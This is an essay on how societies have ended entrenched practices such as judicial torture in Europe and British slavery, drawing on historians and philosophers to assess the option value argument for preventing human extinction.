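# The Historical Record of Societies Reversing Entrenched Moral Practices

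## Why the historical record matters and how to read it

Many societies have outlawed practices that their own courts, churches and property owners once treated as normal. Slavery is the best-known example. Others are serfdom, which tied peasants to a lord's estate; judicial torture, which courts used to extract confessions; and the exclusion of women from the vote. Historians have long disagreed about why these practices ended when they did. Philosophers have since used the same cases as evidence about whether powerful societies tend to end practices they later judge to be serious wrongs, and if so, why and how quickly. Part of the case for protecting humanity from extinction depends on the answer.

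### The option value argument

In economics, an option is worth having when its holder can wait and learn more before choosing. The option value argument applies this idea to human survival. We are unsure which of our values are right and which of our practices are wrong, and later generations can learn more and correct our mistakes only if humanity survives. This possibility of correction is one reason to secure humanity's survival. Not everyone is sure that human extinction would be regrettable, as Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, but this reason should carry some weight even with people who doubt that the future will be good.

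Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, gave an early version of this argument. He argued that if we are deeply uncertain about our ultimate aims, we should preserve and if possible improve our ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards it. He named four conditions for doing this well: much better knowledge and judgement, much better global coordination, greater technology and resources, and values that the process of getting there has not corrupted.

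Survival alone doesn't guarantee any of the four. Rozendal points out in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, part of a 2019 master's thesis, that an option is valuable only if its holder will later be able to choose with better information. So the argument needs the empirical premise that societies that survive tend to correct their moral errors.

Critics doubt that the premise holds where it would matter most. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz examine one future decision, whether to settle space. Future people would refrain for moral reasons only if their values, their understanding of the consequences, and their willingness and ability to coordinate passed a threshold, possibly a high one. But people who passed it would probably have settled space in a fairly decent way anyway. Indifferent or malicious agents control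 most of the worst futures, and they would not use the option not to settle. In a rough model where the value of the future lay between −0.9 and 0.9 with 90% confidence, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option value at 0.07. A forum post, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, similarly objects that a society whose inhabitants could reflect carefully and coordinate would hardly be a dystopia.

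The objection assumes that correction comes from wise and well-meaning people who are already in charge, and few of the societies that gave up slavery or serfdom fit that description. If they changed course only after their rulers came to hold good values, the objection stands. But if rebellion, defeat in war or a cheaper alternative helped bring about the change, then badly governed societies can sometimes correct themselves too, and the option is worth more than the critics allow. The answer also affects priorities. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that reducing existential risk should not be the sole priority for people who take a long view, because many interventions can shape the long-term future in other ways. A poor record of correction would strengthen that position.

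### Three steps of correction

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, divides correction into recognising a wrong and implementing the change. Rozendal separates the motivation to change course from the ability to do so. Together, these distinctions give three steps: people recognise the wrong, enough of them want to act on it, and they have the power to end it.

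Recognition is hard because the relevant knowledge may be scattered among different people. In Williams's example, a philosopher knows that conscious beings deserve protection, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to build a net that spares them. Dolphins benefit only after someone combines these facts and the conclusion reaches the fishermen or a legislature that can regulate them. As for power, Williams cites the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861. If the states had ratified it, the federal government would have lost the power to abolish slavery, and no later amendment could have restored it. Even if every American had then come to see slavery as wrong, the Constitution would still have protected it.

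The wish to act need not come from moral conviction. A landlord who frees his serfs because he fears a revolt has taken the second step just as much as one who frees them out of conscience.

A society may be unlikely to correct a wrong even when no single step towards correction is unlikely. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance that a society recognises a given wrong is 0.8. If it does, the chance that enough people want to act is 0.5, and if they do, the chance that they have the power is 0.5. The chance of correction is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. Making recognition certain would raise this only to 0.25, whereas making power certain would raise it to 0.4, so greater moral insight helps little when the main obstacle is a later step.

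More time makes correction more likely, though less than one might hope. If the chance of correction is 0.2 in each century, independent of the others, the chance of correction within five centuries is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, and a correction in the fifth century would come too late for the victims of the first four. Independence is an optimistic assumption because people who gain from a practice can use the time to protect it. In the extreme case, called lock-in, they protect it so well that later correction becomes very unlikely.

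### Practices, reversals, drivers and lags

An *entrenched practice* is widespread, lawful or customary, and defended by people who gain from it. A *reversal* is the lasting end of such a practice in law and mostly in fact. A *driver* is a cause that made a reversal happen, or happen sooner. The *lag* is the number of years between the first organised campaign against a practice and its reversal.

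The end of a practice usually needs two dates, one for when the law changed and one for when the practice did. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Elizabeth Anderson (2014) describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States all experimented with systems of free labour after slavery, and how the freed people had to contest what their freedom would mean. Much of that was still unsettled on the day of legal emancipation. A history that stops at the statute will make a reversal look faster and more complete than it was for the people concerned. Practice can also change before the law, as when a state stops executing prisoners decades before its parliament repeals the death penalty.

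The starting date also has a weakness. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, says that people in many civilisations questioned slavery and that slaves periodically attacked it, but that no lasting or successful moral campaign appeared before the British movement of the 1700s. The lag for slavery therefore leaves out several thousand years of doubt and revolt. A short lag means that a society moved quickly once its campaigners had organised, even if the wrong had already gone on for a very long time.

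### The hindsight problem

Calling a change a correction assumes that the later view is better. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that our values come from the same history we are judging, so past values trivially trend towards ours. The essay suggests that if Germany had won the Second World War, modern values might be far more authoritarian. Historians in that world could have compiled their own list of corrected errors. So a trend towards our present values is not evidence that values are becoming more correct.

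Forethought offers several explanations of the modern trend that don't involve moral insight. Liberal values may have spread in one big wave, when other values could easily have spread instead. Industrial economies may reward liberal values, or countries may have conformed to one another for the sake of trade and peace. None of these explanations gives a reason to expect further improvement. People also overlook changes that were for the worse by their own standards. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025, according to the essay, factory farms slaughtered over 70 billion land animals.

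One reply is to judge a reversal by standards that the defenders of the practice already accepted. Justice Everywhere's *Moral progress in beliefs and practices* discusses the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams's view that progress in moral belief means "deepening our grasp of existing moral concepts" rather than importing new ones. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress?* (2021) gives the example of the judgement that being gay is unnatural and therefore wrong. The claim that it is unnatural is false on any ordinary reading, because homosexual behaviour is common in other species. The inference from "unnatural" to "wrong" implies that dental anaesthesia is wrong too, which hardly anyone who makes the argument believes. The judgement therefore fails by its holders' own standards, and the critic does not have to assume that being gay is acceptable in order to show this.

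The other reply appeals to the people whom the practice harmed, since we can learn what slaves thought of slavery without relying on twenty-first-century values. The Blog of the APA adds that many people at the time recognised slavery as heinous, and that its defenders were mainly those who stood to gain or who held false beliefs about race. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) develops a fuller theory on similar grounds, asking how we can know that the turn against slavery was a case of learning without assuming that our current beliefs are right. Her answer, summarised in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson 2023), is to evaluate the process of change rather than its result. A change deserves more trust if it came about through the reduction of bias or through practical experiments in new ways of living. For example, in her study of free labour, she finds that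 where freed people helped shape the new labour systems, they won more freedom than the abstract arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them, and they partly corrected racist perceptions.

Neither reply fully removes the problem. Anderson's test still requires a prior judgement about which perceptions were biased. Some victims cannot testify, and Forethought's example is the chicken, which cannot organise or strike. The judgement that slavery was wrong is well supported because it passes both tests and because agreement on it is now very wide. Other cases have less support. In a 2020 Pew survey reported by the Blog of the APA, 94% of respondents in Sweden said that society should accept homosexuality, compared with 7% in Nigeria. Without wide agreement, anyone who counts the Swedish change as a correction has to rely on arguments about error and on what gay people themselves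 report.

### Unknown wrongs in the present

Williams argues that our society is probably causing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many members of society, rather than a few leaders, are responsible.

His first argument, which is inductive, is that nearly every past society had grave moral blind spots while thinking well of itself. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they still crucified people and owned slaves. Like them, we know how far we have come but cannot see how far we have left to go. His second argument, which is disjunctive, is that a society can go wrong on many questions, including who has moral standing, how to punish, and what it owes to the poor abroad or to future generations. If we are 95% confident on each of 15 independent questions that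 our practice is not catastrophic, the chance that we are right on all of them is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%.

That figure assumes the risks are independent. If the fifteen risks were perfectly correlated, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be only 5%. If they were mutually exclusive, it would be 75%. Williams thinks his estimate is conservative, since his list is short and some of the possible errors exclude one another, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. Even so, the calculation illustrates a worry that the inductive argument has to support.

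The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) considers the objection that the present may differ from the past because we now understand morality completely, and finds it arrogant. The more modest claim that we may well have fewer moral blind spots than the Romans did is harder to dismiss, since wide voting rights and a free press give victims more ways to be heard. But Williams's argument needs only one blind spot, and the most likely place to find it is in our treatment of beings who cannot speak for themselves. He makes a bigger concession openly, that he writes for readers who believe in objective moral facts. If values merely drift, our descendants will condemn us whatever we do, and neither their verdict on us nor ours on Rome will show that anyone was wrong.

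His argument changes how one should read the past. 200 Proof Liberals' *Moral Catastrophes and Progress* (2020) discusses it alongside the view of the philosopher Michael Huemer, who takes the decline of slavery, torture and wars of genocide as a sign that societies are converging on objectively better values. The same decline can support both arguments. But a count of known wrongs overstates the rate of correction, because it leaves out wrongs that nobody has recognised yet. If a society commits 100 serious wrongs, recognises 40 of them and ends 30 of those, a historian working from the known cases will find that it corrected three-quarters of its wrongs, when it corrected only 30%.

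It is also unclear which step usually fails. Williams, who admits that he is no historian, suspects that many wrongdoers sincerely believed in what they were doing, which would make recognising the wrong the main obstacle. But in Brown's account, people questioned slavery in one civilisation after another with no lasting result, which suggests that they often lacked the will or the power to act.

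### The choice of cases

The evidence comes from ten groups of cases, chosen so that the suspected drivers of change differ. Public argument accompanied the end of judicial torture in Europe and of slavery in the British Empire. Enslaved people fought for emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Brazil faced foreign pressure, and Prussia and Russia reformed serfdom after military defeat. Groups excluded from voting demanded the vote. Foot-binding and whaling are included to help determine whether a practice can end before a substitute is available. European governments abolished the death penalty against majority opinion, while the Soviet Gulag, China's birth limits and Romania's abortion ban are cases of change under authoritarian governments. The last group covers practices that survived or grew despite moral criticism.

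These cases are not a random sample and could not be, because there is no complete list of entrenched practices to draw from. The share of successes among them is therefore not an estimate of how often societies correct themselves. The cases are useful for studying how reversals came about and how long they took, though comparing those times requires caution because one country's reversal often helped to cause another's.

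This report includes failures because successes alone cannot show what causes a reversal. Suppose organised campaigners were at work in every reversal on the list, but equally determined campaigners also opposed practices that are still with us. A campaign may then be necessary but nowhere near sufficient, and the explanation has to lie in something that the successes had and the failures lacked.

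## The abolition of judicial torture in Europe

For about five hundred years from the mid-thirteenth century, courts in most of continental Europe tortured suspects to make them confess. The practice was legal and openly acknowledged. Judges ordered it, and jurists wrote long treatises on when and how to do it. Between 1734 and 1851, one state after another banned it. Suspects can have had little to do with this, because people in custody had almost no leverage over those who maintained the practice. Historians have looked for the cause mainly in the law of evidence and in changing ideas about pain, and they still disagree.

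### Why courts tortured suspects

*Torture and Plea Bargaining*, by the legal historian John Langbein (1978), traces judicial torture to a rule of evidence that was too strict. Before the thirteenth century, courts settled many hard cases by ordeal, for example with hot iron or water, and trusted God to reveal the truth. The Church effectively ended ordeals in 1215, and human judges had to take over. Italian jurists wanted the new verdicts to be as certain as the old ones were thought to be. Under the system they built, which historians call Roman-canon law, a court could convict someone of a crime punishable by death or maiming only on the testimony of two unimpeachable eyewitnesses or a confession.

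Circumstantial evidence, however strong, was never enough to convict. In Langbein's example, a man runs from a murdered person's house, and the authorities find him with the bloody dagger and the stolen goods. Nobody saw the killing, so the court cannot convict him unless he confesses. Few murders had two eyewitnesses, and no government could let all the other murderers go free. The two-eyewitness rule was hard to evade, but courts could get around the requirement that a confession be voluntary by using torture to force one.

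Jurists set limits on the use of torture. A judge could order it only on "half proof", which meant one eyewitness or enough circumstantial evidence. A dagger and stolen goods, for example, counted as a quarter each and together made a half. Under torture, the suspect had to supply details that, in the words of a German code of 1532, "no innocent person can know", and the magistrate was not allowed to suggest them. If the suspect said he had buried the dagger under an oak tree, someone had to dig there. The confession then counted only if he repeated it without torture a day or so later. If he took it back, the court could torture him again. A suspect who did not confess was supposed to go free unless new evidence turned up.

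The safeguards could not fix torture's basic fault, which is that it tests how much pain a person can bear. An innocent person who knew something about the crime could give a convincing false confession, and some courts barely checked confessions. In the seventeenth century, a burgomaster of Bamberg confessed to witchcraft under torture. While awaiting execution, he wrote to his daughter that he had made it all up: "They never cease to torture until one says something."

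French courts also tortured people they had already convicted. They used the *question préparatoire* before sentencing to obtain a confession, and the *question préalable* just before execution to obtain the names of accomplices. Any explanation of abolition has to account for both, but the rule about two eyewitnesses is relevant only to torture before sentencing.

### The dates and the critics

Frederick II of Prussia abolished most judicial torture in 1740, the year he came to the throne, and the rest in 1754. In Austria, Maria Theresa's criminal code of 1768 still had appendices showing officials how to apply torture properly, according to the University of Oregon's *Judicial Torture in Eighteenth-Century Europe*. She abolished torture in 1776, or in 1777 according to German History in Documents and Images, partly through the efforts of the jurist Joseph von Sonnenfels. Louis XVI of France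 ended the *question préparatoire* in 1780 and provisionally ended the *question préalable* in 1788. Portugal in 1826, Baden in 1831 and the Swiss canton of Glarus in 1851 were among the last to act, according to Kesper-Biermann (2018) in *Security, Transnational Law and Emotions*.

The most famous attack on torture, *On Crimes and Punishments* by the Milanese aristocrat Cesare Beccaria, appeared in 1764. Beccaria argued that torture punishes people before their guilt is proven, and that using it to test the truth often leads courts to convict the innocent. The book went through some 28 Italian editions before 1800 and may well have hastened abolition in France. It came too late to influence abolition in Prussia, which Frederick had completed in 1754.

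Beccaria's arguments were not new either. The Jesuit Friedrich Spee had attacked the use of torture in witch trials in 1631, more than a century before Frederick acted. Langbein calls Beccaria and Voltaire "latecomers" to a critical literature almost as old as the law of torture. In his account, jurists knew the method was defective but kept using it because their law of proof left them no tolerable alternative. This counts against Williams's suspicion that wrongs usually persist because people fail to recognise them, since many educated people recognised the faults of torture for centuries while courts continued to use it.

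### Langbein's explanation

The arguments against torture were old, but they succeeded only in the eighteenth century. In *Torture and the Law of Proof* (1977), Langbein dismissed as a "fairy tale" the usual explanation that Enlightenment writers shamed governments into abolition. His own explanation, which the legal historian Heikki Pihlajamäki summarises in *The Painful Question* (2007), begins with punishment.

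Medieval courts punished serious crimes with death or mutilation, which required full proof. From the sixteenth century onwards, governments could also send serious offenders to row in the galleys, put them to forced labour in workhouses, transport them overseas or imprison them. The law already allowed judges to impose an "extraordinary punishment", usually something short of death, when the evidence was convincing but incomplete. The new penalties made this power far more useful. A judge who was sure of a suspect's guilt could now send him to the galleys on circumstantial evidence alone, without a confession and therefore without torture. Torture stayed lawful, but courts needed it less and less, and they could mostly do without it by the time rulers abolished it.

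The abolition of judicial torture is a case of substitution, in which a society gains another way to get what a practice supplied. On Langbein's account, judges had distrusted evidence from torture for centuries but kept using it until they could punish without it. Lynn Hunt (2004), in *The 18th-Century Body and the Origins of Human Rights*, instead describes him as arguing that torture collapsed because judges could no longer trust that evidence.

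Court records support the claim that torture declined before anyone abolished it. In Munich, according to the University of Oregon, courts used torture in about 44% of criminal inquests in 1650 and 16% in 1690. In Livonia, a Baltic province under Swedish rule, Pihlajamäki found that most torture cases dated from the 1630s and 1640s, after which the number fell drastically. Torture also produced fewer confessions than people often assume. In seventeenth-century Brittany, the historian Véronique Pinson-Ramin found that the *question préparatoire* led to a confession in only about 8% of cases.

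These figures refute the idea that Beccaria's generation brought down a system still in full use, but they are weaker evidence for Langbein's account of the cause. The Munich figures compare only two years in one city, and other changes, such as fewer prosecutions for witchcraft, could have produced the same fall. Langbein's account would be better supported if torture had declined fastest where galleys and workhouses were most available, but the figures from Munich and Livonia do not show this.

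The English case supports his argument better. English juries were not bound by the two-eyewitness rule and could convict on circumstantial evidence, and torture never became part of ordinary English procedure. Greater reluctance to inflict pain can hardly explain this, since, as Hunt notes, English courts sentenced men to disembowelling and quartering and women to burning at the stake.

### Damaška's objections

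The legal scholar Mirjan Damaška raised three objections to Langbein's book in his review, *The Death of Legal Torture* (1978). One was that judges had been able to impose lesser sentences on lesser proof since the thirteenth century, when the law of torture was itself taking shape. If so, this power cannot explain why torture declined four hundred years later. Langbein partly answers this by presenting extraordinary punishment as a medieval institution that courts could use fully only after the galleys and workhouses arrived. But his theory then depends entirely on these new penalties. He has to show that medieval judges found the older lesser penalties inadequate for a suspected murderer, and that the new ones changed what judges did.

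Damaška also pointed out that several German states abolished torture while keeping the old rules of proof. This is a difficulty for Langbein's account, in which torture lost its purpose because judges had gained a way round those rules, since one might then expect the rules to have disappeared before torture or at about the same time. Kesper-Biermann reports that in the early nineteenth century a few of these states had laws that allowed courts to punish suspects for lying or disobedience, which served a similar purpose to torture. Langbein can fairly reply that the old rules did not have to disappear, because judges could live with them as long as they had another way to reach a sentence. But a state that had fully solved its problem of proof would not have needed to punish suspects for disobedience.

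The strongest objection to the view that torture had become superfluous is that judges still wanted confessions in some cases. Extraordinary punishments usually stopped short of death, so a judge who thought that a murderer or a traitor deserved to die still needed full proof. A judge who was unsure of a suspect's guilt still hoped that a confession would settle his doubts. Sentences to the galleys replaced torture in the middling cases, but torture remained useful in the gravest and most doubtful ones. Pierre-François Muyart de Vouglans, a French jurist who published a refutation of Beccaria in 1767, believed that the courts still needed it. Hunt recounts that he weighed the one innocent person falsely convicted against an absurdly large number of guilty people, the "million others" whom he said no court could have convicted without torture.

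If Damaška is right, rulers who abolished torture took away a power that some judges still wanted. A decline in usefulness cannot by itself explain that decision, since rulers could have kept torture legal for rare cases. Langbein's theory also explains little about the *question préalable*, the torture of a condemned man for the names of his accomplices, because the court already had all the proof it needed against him.

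The demand for confessions continued after torture was abolished. Langbein sees a milder counterpart to torture in American plea bargaining, in which a prosecutor offers a lighter sentence to a defendant who pleads guilty. In some places in the 1970s, such pleas accounted for as many as 99% of felony convictions. He accepts that the threat of a longer sentence is far less coercive than the rack, and that a plea is therefore much more reliable than a confession made under torture. But he thinks both systems arose because the formal trial became too demanding for everyday use, so officials pressed the accused to make it unnecessary.

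### Changing beliefs about pain and the body

Historians who emphasise ideas have to explain why arguments against torture that had failed for centuries began to work. Silverman (2001), in *Tortured Subjects*, points to changing beliefs about pain. She studied the records of the high court of Toulouse from 1600 to 1788, and writings by surgeons, religious brotherhoods and people who had watched executions. She argues that many people in early modern France believed that suffering could redeem a person and that pain could draw out truth lodged in the body, so torture made sense to them. As French thinkers came to define truth and pain differently, torture lost this intellectual support, and by the eighteenth century it had become indefensible.

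The obvious objection to Silverman's claim is that critics had been saying since the sixteenth century that torture tests endurance, but the claim is about a wider belief than the one they attacked. A famous trial in the same city shows how long that belief lasted. In 1761 a young man named Marc-Antoine Calas died in Toulouse, and the court convicted his Protestant father, Jean, of murdering him to stop him from becoming a Catholic. In March 1762 officials hung Jean by his hands with an iron weight on his feet and then forced pitchers of water down his throat. He confessed nothing and named nobody, even when the executioner broke him on the wheel. The lawyers who later defended the family did not argue that torture was useless, and one of them wrote that Calas had shown "that heroic resignation that belongs only to innocence". So educated men who attacked the verdict still believed that a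 body in pain revealed the truth.

Hunt thinks that people had to start seeing each human body as separate from others and inviolable, a deeper change than one in the theory of evidence. She finds signs of this in ordinary life after 1750. Opera-goers in Paris began to listen in silence instead of walking about and talking, and two-thirds of Parisian houses now had a separate bedroom. In the British colonies in North America, painters produced four times as many portraits between 1750 and 1776 as in the first half of the century. People who saw bodies this way were more readily horrified by what happened to Calas. Beccaria's general argument then turned their horror at one case into opposition to torture itself. Voltaire himself first saw the affair as an example of religious bigotry, and came to see it as a fault in criminal justice only after reading Beccaria.

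Portraits and bedrooms are indirect evidence, and Hunt concedes that people also bought portraits to show off their status. The dates are a bigger problem for her account. Torture in Munich had fallen steeply by 1690, and Frederick acted in 1740, before most of the changes she describes. But for France, her account explains things that Langbein's cannot. The crown and then the Revolution abolished torture to obtain names as well as confessions, and by 1791 the Revolution had also abolished branding, mutilation and breaking on the wheel, which had nothing to do with proof. In the royal decree of 1788, the crown spoke of punishing wrongdoers with all the moderation "that humanity demands". Governments often justify practical decisions in moral language, but the language they choose shows what they think their subjects want to hear.

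The title of the legal historian Mathias Schmoeckel's long study *Humanität und Staatsraison* (2000) names two causes of abolition, humanity and reasons of state. Reasons of state had long supported torture. Kesper-Biermann explains that early modern officials justified it as a way to protect the public from crime, with little regard for the suspect's safety. In the later eighteenth century, critics began to argue that the state had to guarantee the suspect's safety from the state itself. Abolition also became a mark of a civilised country, so states that kept torture risked looking uncivilised. In 1780 the French reformer Jacques-Pierre Brissot won an academy's essay prize for an attack on French punishments, which he compared to the atrocities of cannibals. The government ordered the academy to stop printing the essay, but it abolished the *question préparatoire* that same year.

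These explanations are more compatible than the dispute over them suggests. Langbein's best explains why courts came to use torture less and why they lost so little when it was abolished. It does not explain why rulers banned a practice that was already fading, or why Prussia did so 86 years before Portugal. To explain that, we also need to consider the beliefs of particular rulers and, in France, a public campaign. If the French campaign began with Beccaria's book, abolition took 16 years for torture before sentencing and 24 for torture before execution. Prussia had no organised campaign from which to measure a lag. Frederick could act alone, and a different king might have waited much longer, so the date of Prussia's abolition looks contingent even if the decline of torture was not.

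### Sweden

Sweden used little judicial torture in the first place. The historian Björn Åstrand found 24 torture cases there from 1474 to 1614. Pihlajamäki searched about 2,000 criminal cases from two districts of Finland, then an integral part of Sweden, in sample years between 1640 and 1744, and found no torture. There were exceptions elsewhere in the kingdom, notably witch trials, in which the crown permitted torture.

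In Livonia, which was also under the Swedish crown, courts did torture suspects. The ruler's values cannot explain this difference from Sweden. Pihlajamäki attributes it to Livonia's lower courts, where the judges were professional lawyers in a province that German learned law had long influenced. This supports Langbein's view that torture belonged to a particular system of proof. But Swedish courts also wanted full proof before they imposed a death sentence, which counts against his claim that the system left courts no tolerable alternative. When the Livonian high court asked about torture in the late seventeenth century, the crown answered that it was an uncertain way to find the truth, and that it was better to leave suspects in obscure cases to God's judgement than to torment and condemn the innocent. Sweden's government thus accepted that some guilty people would escape, decades before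 Frederick came to the throne.

Even so, Sweden kept a form of pressure that, like the German punishments for disobedience, served some of the function of torture. Its law code of 1734 forbade judges to torment anyone into confessing, but in serious cases with strong circumstantial evidence it let them try "hard prison", a harsher kind of confinement, to bring out the truth. A critic whose comment survives among the code's preparatory papers objected that this was torture too and asked for it to be banned as well, but the legislators kept it. The jurist Matthias Calonius later complained that judges had used the permission to shut suspects in dark underground cells and torment them with stench and cold.

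### Torture outside the courts

In 1911 the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* described torture in Europe as a matter of only historical interest. Within a few decades, as Kesper-Biermann recounts, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were torturing people on a massive scale. French forces tortured prisoners during the Algerian War in the 1950s, and in the 1970s Amnesty International accused dictatorships, communist states and democracies of torture. The torturers were now mostly police, soldiers and secret services. They tortured to get information, to frighten a population, to break political opponents, and to get confessions, which no longer had special legal standing but still made prosecution easier.

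The United Nations Convention against Torture, which the General Assembly adopted in 1984, went much further than any eighteenth-century decree. It accepts no justification for torture, including war and public emergency, and forbids courts to use statements obtained by torture, except as evidence against the torturer. By 2017, 162 of the 193 member states had ratified it. Its definition of torture excludes pain from lawful punishments, because several countries in Asia, Africa and the Middle East wanted to keep corporal penalties. Compliance has been poor. Amnesty received reports of torture or other ill-treatment from 141 countries between 2009 and 2013. After the attacks of September 2001, politicians and scholars argued openly for exceptions. In a 2014 Amnesty survey of 21 countries, 36% of respondents thought that torture could sometimes be justified to protect the public.

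Europe therefore abolished torture only as an open, regulated step in criminal trials. That practice has not come back, even under governments that tortured thousands, but state officials have continued to torture prisoners. Because torture no longer has a legal defence, they now have to hide it, often by choosing methods such as sleep deprivation that leave no marks. Historians can count torture cases in seventeenth-century Munich because the courts recorded them, but secrecy has removed such records, so for modern police cells they depend largely on survivors, leaks and organisations like Amnesty.

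## Britain's abolition of the slave trade and slavery

The British slave trade was still flourishing when Parliament banned it in 1807, unlike judicial torture, which was already fading when rulers banned it. The planters who relied on the trade had no equally cheap labour to turn to. Parliament passed an emancipation act in 1833, and the Royal Navy spent decades chasing other countries' slave ships. Since 1944 historians have argued over whether self-interest can explain all this. More recently, historians and philosophers have also asked whether it could easily have turned out otherwise.

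### From the first protests to emancipation

The Quakers, a pacifist Protestant sect, were the first community to question slavery consistently. Quaker settlers at Germantown in Pennsylvania wrote a protest against it in 1688. But other Quakers owned or traded slaves, and the sect did not bar slaveholders from membership until the 1760s and 1770s. Brown told 80,000 Hours that this rule was at first a way of settling what it meant to be a Quaker. London Quakers readily agreed with it because hardly anyone in England held slaves, but their rich and well-connected members balked when American Quakers asked them to lobby Parliament.

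The organised campaign began in 1787, when abolitionists founded a committee in London. They attacked the trade rather than slavery itself because they expected slavery to decline without new captives. Kaufmann and Pape count 102 petitions to Parliament in 1788 and 519 in 1791–92 in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*. The 1791–92 petitions carried about 390,000 signatures, nearly one for every five adult men. The House of Commons passed a bill in 1792, but the House of Lords shelved it. War with revolutionary France then made any reform look dangerous, and one bill after another failed.

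The Commons had only about thirty committed abolitionists, whom their opponents nicknamed the Saints. Kaufmann and Pape argue that they won because both aristocratic parties could gain by helping them. The Tories, who usually governed, could make a concession to public opinion without changing the political system at home, while the Whigs could get the most reform available to them. By 1806 the circumstances had also improved. Victory at Trafalgar had made Britain safer, and abolition no longer looked like a French experiment because Napoleon had restored slavery in the French colonies. A new ministry then took office that was determined to pass abolition.

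The ban on the slave trade did not lead planters to treat their slaves better, and in 1823 the campaigners began to oppose slavery itself. By 1831 their national society had 1,300 local branches. That year the planters' savage response to a slave revolt in Jamaica disgusted much of the British public. The Great Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many Dissenters, the Protestants outside the Church of England who formed the core of the movement. Dissenters now made up about 21% of the electorate. That year voters elected at least 140 members of Parliament who had pledged to support emancipation. The petitions of 1833 carried nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in the country. One petition was half a mile long and carried the names of 350,000 women, according to Lawlor and Wood (2025) in *Climate Change and Lessons from the Abolition of Slavery*.

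The Act of 1833 covered more than 800,000 enslaved people. It made them "apprentices", who had to keep working for their former owners for several years before they were fully free. It also gave the owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of a year's state spending, and gave the enslaved nothing. The Treasury finished repaying the debt only in 2015. Most abolitionists opposed the payment because it implied that one person could rightfully own another. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) defends it as the only practical and peaceful way to end slavery. Lawlor and Wood compare it to a ransom, which a government may be right to pay even though nobody is entitled to demand it. The payment probably removed a serious obstacle, since between 5% and 10% of the British elite appear in the compensation records and Parliament was still full of wealthy men who disliked any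 precedent for taking property. However, nobody can show that emancipation would have failed without it.

Apprenticeship went badly. Masters treated their workers no better than before, and the workers no longer wanted to labour under coercion. Campaigners complained that the country had paid £20 million and still had slavery, and after more petitions the government ended the system in August 1838. Counting from 1787, it took 20 years to outlaw the British slave trade, 46 to pass the emancipation act and 51 to end forced apprenticeship.

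### Whether slavery had stopped paying

The historian Eric Williams, later prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, gave the best-known economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* divides Williams's argument into two parts, first that the West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable, and second that after American independence a belief in free markets spread in Britain and turned opinion against the sugar planters' protected trade. On this account, Britain gave up slavery when British capitalists no longer needed it, and the moral campaign mattered much less than Victorian historians believed.

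Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) disputed the claim that Britain's slave economy was already declining when Britain banned the slave trade. Its title suggests that Britain deliberately destroyed a healthy part of its own economy. According to figures that Kaufmann and Pape take from Drescher, British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and both shares were rising. The British West Indies accounted for 21% of Britain's overseas trade in 1803–07, their highest share ever. The decline came in the 35 years after the ban, when sugar output in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter while output in competing slave economies more than tripled.

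These figures measure how much the colonies produced and traded, but planters can produce record crops and still lose money if prices fall. *Does Decline Make Sense?* (2003) revives part of Eric Williams's case on this ground, using sugar prices and estimated slave prices from the Jamaica Archives to argue that the planters faced rapid decline around 1800. If so, the planters Drescher describes were less prosperous than their output suggests. That would not show that their troubles caused abolition. Struggling planters had more reason to want cheap labour, and the West India interest fought the ban. Poorer planters might have been weaker opponents, but the planters had 20 to 36 firm supporters in the Commons in the years before 1807 and 35 to 56 in the mid-1820s.

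The claim about free markets has lasted longer, but the politics of sugar count against its simplest form. In 1841 a Whig government proposed to cut the duties that protected colonial sugar from foreign competition. Free traders wanted cheaper sugar, but most abolitionists opposed the plan because much foreign sugar came from slave plantations in Cuba and Brazil. The dispute brought down the government. Parliament did not equalise the duties until 1846, and *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* finds that British consumers then gained considerably from more trade with the slave economies. Free trade therefore gave British buyers a reason to abandon the West Indian planters without giving them a reason to object to slavery.

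A weaker version of the economic argument is more convincing. Logos' *What We Owe the Past* holds that the lasting value of Eric Williams's book is that it discusses the end of slavery together with the history of capitalism. Economic growth had enlarged the class that sustained the campaign. About three-quarters of Dissenters were middle-class or artisans, compared with about a third of the population, and their numbers grew with the towns. Commerce therefore helped to end slavery by giving its opponents money, organisation and eventually votes, even while slavery was still profitable.

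### What abolition cost Britain

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that ending the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income each year from 1808 to 1867. They also estimate that about 5,000 people died in the effort, mostly from disease. The 1.8% figure combines government spending with the income and savings that Britons gave up.

| Source of loss | Yearly average, % of national income |
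|---|---|
| Diplomatic, legal and naval costs | 0.05 |
| Compensation to planters | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Income from trading slaves and from supplying the traders | 0.55 |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Lost exports to the sugar colonies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |
| Total given | 1.78 |

The eight items add up to 1.95. The difference from the stated total equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have left that item out to avoid double-counting goods sold to slave traders.

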